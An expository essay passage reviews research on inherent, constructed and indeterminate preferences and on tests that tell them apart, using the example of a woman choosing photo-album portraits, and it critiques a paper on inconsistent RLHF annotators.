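### The dispute over inherent preferences

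In 2008, the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* published an exchange about whether researchers had taken the idea of constructed preferences too far. Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor who had himself discovered several context effects, began it with an article whose title refers to a pillow. He had been satisfied with his sleeping arrangements, but when he came across the pillow, he liked it immediately. He suggested that he had a dormant preference for such a pillow before he knew it existed.

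Simonson accepted that context influences choices. He argued that people find it hard to judge absolute values, such as what a feature is worth, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. In his view, experiments exploited this weakness by using unusual tasks, and researchers then drew sweeping conclusions from the results. He expected more stable, "inherent" preferences to matter more when people experience a product, because the comparisons that influenced their choice are then less prominent.

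*The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) quotes Simonson's definition of inherent preferences as "stable preference components or dispositions" that a person has over a long period, even before anyone tests them. In his reply to the commentators, *Regarding inherent preferences*, Simonson uses liquorice and chilli peppers as examples. He assumes that how much someone will like them is largely determined before she first tastes them. He denies that this dormant preference is an attitude stored in her mind, conscious or not. It can also change while dormant, if the tastes that make it up change.

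Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008), in *Preference construction and preference stability*, reply that preferences can be both constructed and stable, and that existing research already acknowledged stable ones. If someone builds a preference once and remembers it, or rebuilds it in the same way each time, her answers will be stable. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports supporting experiments in which the options in one choice affected how people weighted different attributes, and the effect persisted in a later choice. So finding the same preference next month would not show that the woman held it before the first question.

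Bettman and colleagues also argue that context can affect the experience itself, not only people's predictions of what they will like. This is a problem for Simonson, who hoped that experience would bring out the inherent preference. In a 2008 study by Plassmann and colleagues, people tasting the same wine found it more pleasant when they saw a higher price, but the difference disappeared when they later tasted it without prices. Most people drink wine knowing roughly what it cost, so the blind tasting may not be a better measure of their real taste.

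Their remaining objection is that "inherent" is unclear. They would rather study the conditions that make preferences stable, which researchers can do without deciding whether the preferences existed beforehand.

### Dispositions and the choices they leave open

Kivetz and colleagues try to combine the two views. They replace inherent preferences with dispositions, which may come from genes, early childhood, needs or values. For example, a child who has never eaten chocolate may already be disposed to like sweet foods, and will prefer chocolate to broccoli when she tries them. An adult may be disposed towards faster computing but have no view about processor cores until she has to choose a computer. Likewise, a fan of the Nintendo Wii may have wanted lifelike games without having any preference for motion-sensitive remotes before they existed.

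They also point out that many effects cited as evidence of construction depend on existing preferences. Suppose the printer offers a plain cover for £10 and a linen one for £40, then adds a stained linen cover, also for £40. The stained cover can make the clean linen one more attractive, an effect known as asymmetric dominance. The effect occurs only in people who already prefer clean linen to stained linen at the same price.

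This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people have no prior preferences at all. But it does not show that the woman had a preference between linen at £40 and plain at £10, the comparison that the stained cover affects. She can know that clean is better than stained and cheap is better than expensive without knowing how much money a nicer cover is worth.

Kivetz and colleagues use a model from Tversky and Simonson (1993) to represent both influences:

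V(x, C) = v(x) + θ g(x, C)

Here V is the value that an option x appears to have when the choice set is C. The term v(x) is its value regardless of the other options, g(x, C) is the effect of those options, and θ is the weight of that effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plain cover has a v of 6 and the clean linen cover has a v of 5.5. If the stained cover adds 0.8 to the clean linen and θ is 1, the linen is ahead by 6.3 to 6. If the linen's v were only 3, the same addition would raise it to 3.8, still far behind the plain cover.

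A settled preference can therefore coexist with changing choices, particularly when the options are close. But the model assumes that v exists, so fitting the model to someone's choices cannot prove that assumption. Kivetz and colleagues accept that such models are only "paramorphic", in the sense that Goldberg used for his formulas. They also admit that it is currently hard to test whether a disposition or the situation produced a particular choice. Even the pillow might have appealed to Simonson because of something in the shop that he did not notice.

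There is some evidence that people have baseline preferences that situations change temporarily. Simon and colleagues found that while people make a choice, they shift the weight they give to each attribute to support the option they are moving towards. When the same people repeated the task six to eight weeks later, their weights had returned almost to their original levels. The weights then shifted again to support the new choice, even if it differed from the first. The baseline may be the product of earlier choices, but it existed before the second choice.

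A child's liking for chocolate before she has tasted it resembles the woman's unformed view about paper weight. Something about the child already determines whether she will like it, but she hasn't had the experience that would reveal the answer. Her liking isn't a tacit goal, because she has no standard she can apply yet. If we allow dormant preferences like this one, we have to say what would count against one. Otherwise we could credit the woman with a dormant preference for anything she later came to like. That would be reasonable if she would have liked the thing however she first came across it, but not if her liking depended on a salesman's charm.

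### The discovered preference hypothesis

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who tried to discredit preference reversals in 1979, accepted in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour. He wrote that economists keep the theory because no alternative accomplishes as much. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, a different explanation of how people come to have stable preferences.

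According to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but find out what they are through reflection and practice. He describes three stages. Beginners choose impulsively and somewhat at random. With repetition, feedback and a reason to care about the outcome, their choices become more consistent and reflect what they want. Finally, they learn to take into account that other people are choosing rationally too.

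If Plott is right, beginners' answers vary because they have not yet discovered the preference that the experimenter wants to measure, and the argument from changing answers relies on evidence gathered too early. James Cox and David Grether reported in 1996 that preference reversals largely disappeared when people repeated the pricing task in certain auctions, as Plott would expect.

But people would also become consistent with practice if they constructed a preference and then stuck to it. To separate the two explanations, we need to know whether people who start from different places end up with the same preference. If they are discovering a preference they already had, arbitrary differences at the start should wear off, but in Ariely and colleagues' auctions these differences persisted. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people adjusted their bids towards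 the prices they saw in earlier rounds, even though other people's bids should not have changed what the item was worth to them. They called this effect "shaping".

Experience can also reduce one inconsistency while increasing another. In a 2009 experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, the usual preference reversals faded with market experience, but the opposite kind became more common. People do learn from markets, but they may be learning how to bid rather than what they had wanted all along.

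### How preferences become stable

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, took a middle position. They suggested that people construct preferences when they first encounter a type of product, and develop stable ones with experience. In three experiments, they tested which parts of experience matter.

The first experiment used unpleasant noises, so that none of the 84 students would have an established taste. The noises varied in loudness and length, and each earned a number of points that counted towards the student's payment. The students began with 20 trials in one of four groups:

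- **Information:** they read descriptions of the noises.
- **Trial:** they read each description and heard the noise.
- **Easy choice:** they chose between two noises that were equally loud and long, but one earned fewer points, and then heard their choice.
- **Hard choice:** they chose between noises where they had to trade points against loudness or length, and then heard their choice.

Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises, hearing the selected noise each time, and finally divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student chose a noise that she later rated below the alternative.

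In the trial group, violations fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. They fell significantly in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely take this as a sign that the hard choices had already stabilised that group's preferences. However, none of their planned comparisons between groups found a significant difference in total violations, which weakens the evidence.

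Students who had first made easy choices expressed stronger preferences in the main task than those who had first made hard ones, but nothing suggests that these preferences were more stable. The students may have mistaken the ease of the early choices for knowledge of what they wanted. Similarly, if the assistant first asks the woman to choose between a sharp and a blurred copy of the same photograph, she may feel surer of her taste in portraits without having learned anything about it.

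In the second experiment, half of 182 students chose between two products, such as bicycles or televisions, and the rest only read about them. All of them then estimated how important each attribute was to the average student and gave a range of values they would accept around each estimate. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, but the reported difference would not reach the usual level of significance in a two-sided test. Estimates about the average student are also only indirect evidence of the students' own preferences.

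In the final experiment, 39 students made 12 choices based on their own preferences, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens used. Over the 12 choices, they chose faster and gave narrower ranges for the importance of price, capacity and power. Their choices contradicted their own ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the early choices were barely better than chance and the later ones were still far from settled.

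This experiment had no comparison group, and the later choices were closer in time to the ratings. More importantly, the students' final ratings served as the standard, so a fall in violations shows that their choices moved towards those ratings. This would happen whether they were discovering an existing preference or forming a new one. Hoeffler, Ariely and West (2006) later studied how early experiences affect what people go on to try, and argued that the preferences people develop depend on the path they took.

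Hoeffler and Ariely also distinguish becoming more consistent from acquiring a taste. Many people dislike their first beer, begin with sweeter and lighter ones, and later prefer bitter ones. Their ideal has changed, so they are not getting closer to the one they started with. If a drinker says at forty that she has discovered she likes bitter beer, it would be odd to conclude that she liked it at eighteen.

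### Settled at one level, open at another

Both sides in the 2008 exchange accept that people bring something to a question and work out the rest. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything There?* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff describes a range of views about how much they bring. The philosophy of articulated values, at one end, assumes that people already have a view on almost anything a researcher might ask about, so the researcher's task is to ask clearly. The philosophy of basic values, at the other end, assumes that people have firm views only on familiar questions and must derive their other answers from a few general values. Intermediate views hold that people have moderately detailed values, which leave them less to work out.

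Fischhoff thinks the right view depends on the question. People are more likely to have articulated values when a topic is familiar and matters to them, when they have experienced the consequences, and when their roles do not conflict. The woman has framed many photographs and knows that she prefers black and white, but she has never bought a linen cover. The question about the second wife matters a great deal to her, but she has to answer it both as her mother's daughter and as her father's.

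A person can be settled at one of these levels and undecided at another. The woman may be quite sure that she wants to honour the people who brought her up and that she doesn't want to humiliate anyone, yet be undecided about one full-page portrait. That indecision is no evidence that she lacks the general values. Or she may be certain that her grandmother should have the first page, but not know whether she is honouring age, closeness or the person who paid for the flowers.

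Fischhoff's range measures how much work a person has to do to reach an answer, not whether that work could properly lead to more than one answer. A goal near the basic end may therefore already be settled, as the woman's £60 limit was, and the person may need help only with the reasoning.

We should therefore ask whether the values the woman brought to a particular question about her album were enough to answer it, not whether she "has preferences" about the album. This assumes, however, that those values stay the same while she works out what they imply.

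### When putting a concern into words changes it

The philosopher Charles Taylor gives a reason to doubt this assumption in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977). He contrasts describing an independent object with articulating what we desire or consider important. Calling a table brown does not change the table. But when someone tries to put into words a concern that is still unformed or confused, Taylor argues, her formulation "does not leave its object unchanged", because it shapes her sense of what she wants.

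In one of his examples, a man trying to lose weight thinks of overeating as degrading, until someone persuades him to see it as a question of how much satisfaction he will get overall. He may still want to eat less, but his struggle has changed, because he is now comparing pleasures instead of defending his dignity.

The woman might have a similar experience with her father's second wife. A group picture in the draft makes her uneasy, and at first she cannot say why. If she calls the feeling loyalty to her mother, she will probably respect it and remove the picture. If a friend suggests it is resentment, she may recognise the feeling, be rather ashamed of it, and leave the picture in. The name she accepts affects how much authority she gives the unease, and either one might then seem to her to be what she had felt all along.

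Taylor thinks that people can deceive themselves about what matters to them, and that a better articulation can correct a worse one. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Resistance. Taylor argues that the young man faces a dilemma only because both already have a claim on him, which he did not create by choosing. Similarly, the woman cannot turn her unease into a concern about paper quality by calling it one.

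This is a problem for a scheme that starts with S and lists the rankings that fit it. S is supposed to contain what she had settled before the question. If finding words for her concern changes S, her final ranking may not have fitted S at the start. The recognition condition for tacit goals doesn't solve this, because she might have recognised whichever of the two names came first.

### Making up one's mind

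Richard Moran discusses Taylor's view in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) and asks how saying what we think or want could affect what we think or want, since merely believing that we are in a state of mind does not put us in it. He answers that people can take two stances towards their own attitudes. A person taking the theoretical stance treats her attitude as a fact to discover from evidence, as another observer would. When she takes the deliberative stance, she considers the reasons and makes up her mind, and what she then says expresses a commitment.

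For example, someone in therapy may learn from her own behaviour that she feels betrayed by a sibling. She may accept the evidence but still be unable to say, when she thinks about the sibling, that there was any betrayal. She knows about the attitude much as her therapist does. Moran also uses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution only as evidence of what he will do, he cannot rely on it, because whether he keeps it is up to him.

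The woman could likewise go through her phone and notice that she has deleted every picture of the second wife. Even if she correctly predicted from this that she would leave the second wife out of the album, that would not settle whether she should. She might instead respond to the evidence by including her.

Moran's two stances, discovering what one's goal is and making up one's mind, do not correspond to tacit and indeterminate goals. Moran takes from Gareth Evans the observation that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about the world and not by examining yourself. You would do this even if you had held a firm opinion for years. Similarly, the woman judges portraits of her mother by looking at the portraits. Applying a settled standard may feel to her much like making up her mind, so the feeling is poor evidence of which she is doing.

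Moran's account helps separate a decision from a constructed preference. When the woman decides to include the second wife because every guest should appear, her answer rests on a reason she is prepared to defend. When she says she would pay £80 for the linen cover, she would mention the texture or the age of the album, but these reasons would have supported £25 just as well. She settled on £80 because of the opening number, which she would not offer as a reason. If she learned about its influence and still chose to pay £80, the figure would become her decision from then on.

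### Where the division holds

The three-way division works best when putting a goal into words doesn't change the person's judgments. The photographer suggested "at eye level", which described the portraits the woman was already choosing. If she would have sorted them the same way without the phrase, her goal was tacit.

It also works for an indeterminate goal when she can name her concerns but has not yet decided how to weigh them. She may think hard and end with a new commitment, but we can still say which answers were open to her beforehand. The linen cover is an even clearer case, at least in principle, because nothing she had settled favoured one price over the other.

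Her unease about the group picture does not fit any of the three categories. It was not tacit, because more than one verdict could have emerged from it. Calling it constructed would ignore how much the feeling constrained what she could honestly say. Calling it indeterminate would mean counting every ranking she could reach through a faithful description of the feeling, but which descriptions count as faithful may depend on the one she accepts. Once she has called the feeling resentment, "loyalty" looks like an excuse, though she might have found "resentment" insulting if she had settled on loyalty first.

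The division can sort some comparisons even here. She may prefer a good group picture to one where the second wife is a blur in the crowd, whichever name she accepts, and if so, that preference was already settled. For the rest, we can say what she had settled by Thursday and what she had settled by Friday, but we may have no neutral way to say whether Friday's answer was already there on Thursday. Such cases are probably more common when people choose how to treat their families than when they choose covers, though none of the experiments above measured this.

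## Tests for telling the three apart

The assistant cannot observe what the woman had settled before it spoke to her, so it can only ask her questions and see how she responds. Almost any delegate could use six tests: ask for the rule behind her judgments, ask for verdicts on particular cases, repeat a question later, ask it using a different procedure, let her say she hasn't decided, and offer a formulation to see whether she recognises it.

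### What the definitions predict

If the woman's goal is tacit, her verdicts should agree across days, arrangements and equivalent procedures, apart from occasional mistakes. She should rarely choose a "not decided" option, and she should reject wrong formulations of her goal as well as accept right ones. She should have trouble only when asked for a rule.

If her goal is indeterminate, the results should vary from one comparison to the next. She should prefer the group pictures to the blurred crowd as consistently as anyone. On comparisons her goal leaves open, she will probably say she hasn't decided, if the assistant allows that answer. If it doesn't, her answer may depend on her mood or on the wording.

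A person who has constructed a preference when asked will have an answer and a reason ready. Only asking her again using a different procedure is likely to show that she constructed it.

| Test | Tacit goal | Indeterminate goal | Constructed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for the rule** | No rule, or one that her verdicts contradict | Names her concerns but not how to weigh them | A plausible reason that would support other answers equally well |
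| **Ask for verdicts on cases** | Steady verdicts that fit one ranking, even after shuffling | Steady on some comparisons, hesitant or changeable on the open ones | Prompt answers that fit one another |
| **Repeat the question later** | Same answer | May differ, or may reflect a decision made since | Same answer if she remembers the first or meets the same cues |
| **Ask by a different procedure** | Matching answers | Forced answers may conflict on the open comparisons | Different answer, provided she has not already given one |
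| **Offer "not decided" or a costly postponement** | Declines | Accepts on the open comparisons, perhaps at a cost | May accept beforehand, but declines once she has an answer |
| **Offer a formulation** | Accepts correct ones and rejects incorrect ones | Could adopt any of several, but had not meant one in particular | Accepts whatever fits the answer she thinks she gave |

The column for indeterminate goals describes someone who knows that the matter is open. Someone who hasn't noticed this and simply answers will give responses like those in the last column. Someone with a non-attitude should give different answers to the same question on different occasions.

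### Why repetition is not enough

Repeating a question is the easiest of these tests and catches random answers well, but it is much worse at separating tacit goals from constructed preferences. If the woman said last week that she would pay £80 for the linen cover, she may say £80 again today because she remembers her answer or because the assistant opened with £100 again. In either case, her offer for the matching box would also be consistent with the £80.

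Researchers can produce this kind of stability by using a single procedure. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes this as a common way to keep preferences complete in experimental psychology. The psychologist Duncan Luce, for example, specified that he was studying preferences expressed in choices, not in judgments. This is a reasonable way to define a subject of study, but people may express different preferences when asked in another way.

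Asking the woman again by a different procedure may not solve the problem, because she may adjust her second answer to match her first. The assistant can no longer measure her state before the first question, so it cannot find out what she would have said if it had started at £10 and she had never heard £100.

Experimenters get round this by randomly assigning each person to one procedure, so that nobody answers twice. If the groups are large, they should be alike in every other way, so any sizeable difference between their answers comes from the procedure. In the poll about communist reporters, the order of the questions changed the answers of at least 36% of people. The share could be as high as 90%, because the percentages who said yes in the two groups add up to 110%, so at least 10% would have said yes either way. The comparison cannot show which individuals the order influenced.

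An assistant has only one woman to ask, but it can randomise across her comparisons. Suppose it shows her 40 pairs of portraits and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which picture goes on the left. If she picks the left-hand picture 28 times or more, position is probably affecting her choices, since chance alone would produce this less than 1% of the time. The method doesn't work for the linen cover, because there is only one, and her first price would affect her prices for the other extras.

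### Letting people postpone a choice

Offering "not decided" as an answer avoids some of these problems, but people might choose it to save effort or reject it to seem decisive. Economists have therefore designed experiments in which choosing that option has consequences.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested postponement with real goods. People saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets, drawn from five that cost about the same but had different strengths. One group had to pick a headset every time, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, everyone made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and a quarter won the headset they chose. Winners who had postponed at that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who switched from an earlier choice lost £4 or £6. Postponing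 therefore made sense for someone who might change her mind but wasted money if she already knew what she wanted.

About 35% of the people who could postpone did so at least once, and they postponed on nearly half of the menus on average. One participant chose headset v from a menu of v, w and y, and headset z from a menu of z, w and y, but postponed whenever v and z were both on offer. These answers fit a ranking that puts v and z above the other two but leaves them unranked against each other. An incomplete ranking of this kind fitted better than a complete one for 81% of those who postponed, though it fitted only 30% of them perfectly.

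If forced choices fill gaps, they should also contradict one another more often. Costa-Gomes and colleagues counted the people who never made a choice reversal, such as picking x when y was available and later picking y when x was available. In the forced group, 57% made no reversals, compared with 71% of those who could postpone choosing. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two experiments. *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”* (2022) gives similar figures of 56% and 72% with fewer people excluded.

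However, people who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers subtracted the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4. In another experiment, with lotteries, they found no significant overall difference between the groups. These results are only modest evidence that forcing people to choose makes them inconsistent in general. The effect is clearer among people who described themselves as indecisive on a questionnaire. When they had to choose, 47% of the most indecisive third were free of reversals, compared with 78% when they could postpone. The most decisive third did about equally well either way.

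People also postpone for reasons unrelated to unsettled preferences. The first experiment included menus with a single headset, where postponing could only lose them money. Of the 147 people who could postpone, 58 still did so on at least one of these menus, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

The same data suggest that asking people about their preferences changes what is measured. In the forced group, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although nobody received new information about the headsets. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people were learning their preferences by introspection, but participants may equally have been remembering their earlier choices and sticking to them.

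### Skipping a question and tossing a coin

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, put the researcher in the position of a delegate. More than 1,300 people compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One bet paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate her preferences, then paid her based on the choice they predicted she would make in a question she never saw. She could skip any comparison and the estimate would ignore it, whereas an answer she didn't stand behind could only mislead the researchers choosing for her.

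In the main sample, 39% of people skipped at least one comparison because they could not rank the bets, but this happened in only about 3% of all comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous options, 76% skipped at least once. People could also say they were indifferent, and they took longest to respond when they said they could not rank the bets.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the gaps came from unsettled tastes about risk rather than uncertainty about verbs, so more information would not have closed them. Among people who felt certain of their estimate of how likely the word was to be a verb, 36% still skipped a comparison, against 43% of those who were uncertain. Other people received the exact probability, and just as many of them skipped. Information would, however, settle the woman's missing view about paper weight.

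The same people also compared the bets without being able to skip, and 95% of them reversed at least one preference they had stated as strict. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret this as incompleteness that people did not report or did not know about. But a single reversal was enough to count, and ordinary slips would produce many. Someone who answers one comparison in 20 wrongly has an 87% chance of at least one slip in 40. People also reversed most often on comparisons that other people tended to skip, which is stronger evidence of incompleteness. Slips alone would not explain this overlap unless those comparisons were also the easiest to get wrong.

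Another approach lets people leave the choice to chance. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), people chose whether to draw a ball from an urn with a known mix of red and black balls or from one with an unknown mix. They won €15 if the ball was their chosen colour. Over 21 decisions, the number of winning balls in the known urn fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five, or rose from 0 to 100. Each time, people could also let a fair random device choose the urn.

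Suppose someone thinks the unknown urn gives her a 45% chance of winning. She should pick the known urn when it has more than 45 winning balls and the unknown one when it has fewer, so she has a reason to use the device only when the known urn has exactly 45. But if she thinks the chance could be anything from 38% to 52%, she cannot rank the urns when the known one has 40, 45 or 50 winning balls, and might use the device all three times. About half of the participants used it more than once. Hardly anyone did so in a second experiment that replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

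In the published article *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) argue more narrowly that the pattern rules out complete preferences only if Certainty Independence is also assumed. They add that some people may simply like randomising. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, a follow-up experiment charged people a small amount to use the device. About half of those who had used it repeatedly were never willing to pay, which fits incomplete preferences, and about a third always were, which fits a taste for randomising. *Difficult Decisions* also reports that people who show signs of incomplete preferences are more likely to randomise deliberately.

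The urns are weaker evidence of indeterminate goals than the bets on verbs, because everyone presumably wanted the €15 and was unsure how likely the unknown urn was to pay it. A coin toss may also suit someone who is indifferent. Gerasimou (2021) reports evidence that experiments can separate indifference from indecision if people are allowed to choose more than one option. Without such a check, an assistant that sees the woman toss a coin between two portraits cannot tell whether she is content with both or unable to rank them.

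### Defending a choice one did not make

The recognition test relies on a principal knowing her own view when she sees it. This can easily fail. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. In most of the other cases, they explained the choice without difficulty, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

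Choice blindness also occurs with tastes and moral opinions. In a 2010 study, shoppers chose between two jams they had tasted or two teas they had smelled, and noticed no more than a third of the swaps when they were given the other one. In 2012, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the statements on a survey of moral views after people had filled it in. When people read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. A 2014 experiment found that people who were given the face they had not chosen were more likely to choose that face later.

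When an assistant reads back "you wanted a full-page portrait of your father's second wife" and the woman agrees, her agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, and its strength depends on how often she would accept a wrong formulation. If she accepts 90% of correct formulations and 20% of incorrect ones, her agreement multiplies the odds that a formulation is correct by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If she accepts 80% of the incorrect ones, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. The assistant can estimate how often she accepts incorrect formulations by including some that it expects to be wrong, without claiming that she said any of them.

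The swaps in these experiments show that accepting an answer and giving fluent reasons for it are poor evidence of what someone wanted earlier. They do not show that people had no preference when they chose. People may have accepted the wrong photograph because they had little reason to suspect a swap, or they may have slightly preferred the first face and forgotten why. A person's verdicts on new pictures are better evidence, because there is no earlier answer to defend.

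### Raters who contradict themselves

Developers of language models often rely on ratings without testing them in any of these ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare or score a model's outputs. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers use its predictions to train the first. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that developers should check whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

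One classification divides annotators' responses into four types. Two of them, non-attitudes and constructed preferences, are concepts from older research on surveys and choices. The third, a measurement artifact, results from a problem with the task, such as confusion about the scale. The fourth, a genuine preference, reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if she has not fully formed it.

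Ghafouri and colleagues' diagnostics check whether an annotator's answers stay consistent when something irrelevant changes. Different scores for the same item at different times suggest a non-attitude, and different scores for equivalent wordings suggest a constructed preference. Reversing the order of two responses can expose careless answering. Comparing scores on different items that involve the same value can show whether the annotator has a coherent position. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between repeats so that people don't recall their earlier scores. They also suggest giving different wordings to different annotators, as in random assignment.

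The paper applies some of these diagnostics to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored responses from language models, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful various requests would be, both on scales that run to 100. The paper compares similar prompts rated by the same person and counts a pair as inconsistent if the scores differ by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

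The annotators may have had good reason for some of the differences in these totals. The person had scored the same response both times in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs, so many of the other scores may differ because one response was better. An appendix reports a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, in which 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) were inconsistent. The rate evidently depends a great deal on which pairs count as comparable.

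The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction the researchers expected. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definitions do not fit the totals.) The three pairs with equivalent wording are a better test, and 16.7% of their ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

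Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted the cases by type, as shown below.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
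| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a view about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

All 44 cases had failed the same test, so it could not sort them. The researchers relied instead on the content of each exchange, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, the quality of the response, and the pattern of scores. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or requested tasks. They treat this association as support for their categories, but they had used content as one of the criteria for assigning them. Someone who cares whether an assistant sounds warm might have a real view about "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in which case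 the different scores might come from boredom.

We also can't infer from the sorting how common genuine preferences are, because only inconsistent ratings were eligible. This would have excluded settled preferences that annotators reported accurately, as well as constructed ones they repeated from memory. The diagnostics also miss annotators who consistently misread a criterion, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so passes every repetition. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend other methods, including interviews, for finding out how people interpret the criteria.

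### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

In the paper's simulated panels of five people, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives counts instead, with verdicts changing for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

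This filter measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. It did not use repeated items. An annotator who rates mild privacy questions differently from serious ones could therefore look less consistent than someone who gives every privacy question the same score. The changed verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people value. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

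Ghafouri and colleagues also reply to two simpler explanations. One is that the inconsistencies are noise, which better statistical models could absorb. They answer that the four types need different treatment, and that inconsistent annotators lean towards permissive ratings instead of scattering evenly. Their first point is stronger, because the second depends on the measure of variation within themes. Noise could also account for much of the basic inconsistency. If someone has a fixed opinion but her scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, two scores for the same item will differ by 15 or more about 29% of the time, though noise of that size would almost never turn a 10 into a 100.

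The other explanation is inattention. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. That would be good evidence against general carelessness, but the paper gives no separate figures for those annotators. Attention can also vary between items, so a person may read an item about a reactor carefully and one about a greeting carelessly.

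### Testing the album

For the portraits, the assistant could show the woman a shuffled set, then mix some of them with new ones a few days later. Suppose she gives the same verdict on 18 of 20 repeats, a picture's position makes no difference, and she rarely says that she can't decide. She also rejects "smiling" as a description and accepts "at eye level", and her verdicts on new pictures are consistent with both answers. Her goal is then very probably tacit. Memory might explain some of the repeated verdicts, but not her verdicts on the new pictures.

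On whether to include the second wife, she can name both concerns but not say which should take priority. She would rather pay the printer a late fee than decide today. If the assistant insists on an answer, she leaves the second wife out after a conversation about her mother and includes her after one about her father. Slightly better paper for the group pictures does not settle the choice, so she is probably not indifferent. The late fee alone would not be enough evidence, because she might be paying it to avoid an unpleasant conversation.

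For the linen cover, the assistant needs to test the woman's preference before mentioning any price. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe experiments in which people go through a list of amounts and mark where they are sure of their preference and where they are unsure. The woman might be sure that she would pay £5 and wouldn't pay £150, but unsure about most amounts in between. The assistant would then know that her limit was open, although the range of the list might influence where she drew the lines.

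The test comes too late if she has already said £80, because she can then repeat the figure, defend it and decline to postpone, just as she would if she had settled on it years ago. The assistant can still tell her that it started with £100 and that people given a lower starting number often give a lower answer, then ask whether she wants to keep hers.

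## Choosing how to elicit and specify each kind of goal

Once the assistant has a fair idea which points are tacit and which are open, it has to decide what to ask and what to write down. The woman cannot state her standard for portraits of her mother, so the assistant should learn it from her verdicts. She has no view yet on her father's second wife, so the assistant should leave that point open until she decides. Her price for the linen cover will depend partly on how the assistant asks for it, so the assistant should choose the question carefully and record it.

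### Learning a tacit goal from verdicts

Suppose the assistant lists ten features that might matter in portraits of the mother, such as soft light, an unforced smile and a camera at eye level. The woman's standard might require any combination of them, from none to all ten, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidate rules.

Ten pictures can be enough to find the right rule among the 1,024. Each picture should have nine of the features and lack a different one. If the woman accepts the picture that lacks eye level, the assistant can discard the 512 rules that require eye level, and if she rejects it, the assistant can discard the other 512. Each verdict halves the remaining rules, so one is left after ten verdicts. In information theory, a yes-or-no question that splits the options evenly supplies one bit, and picking one rule out of 1,024 takes ten bits.

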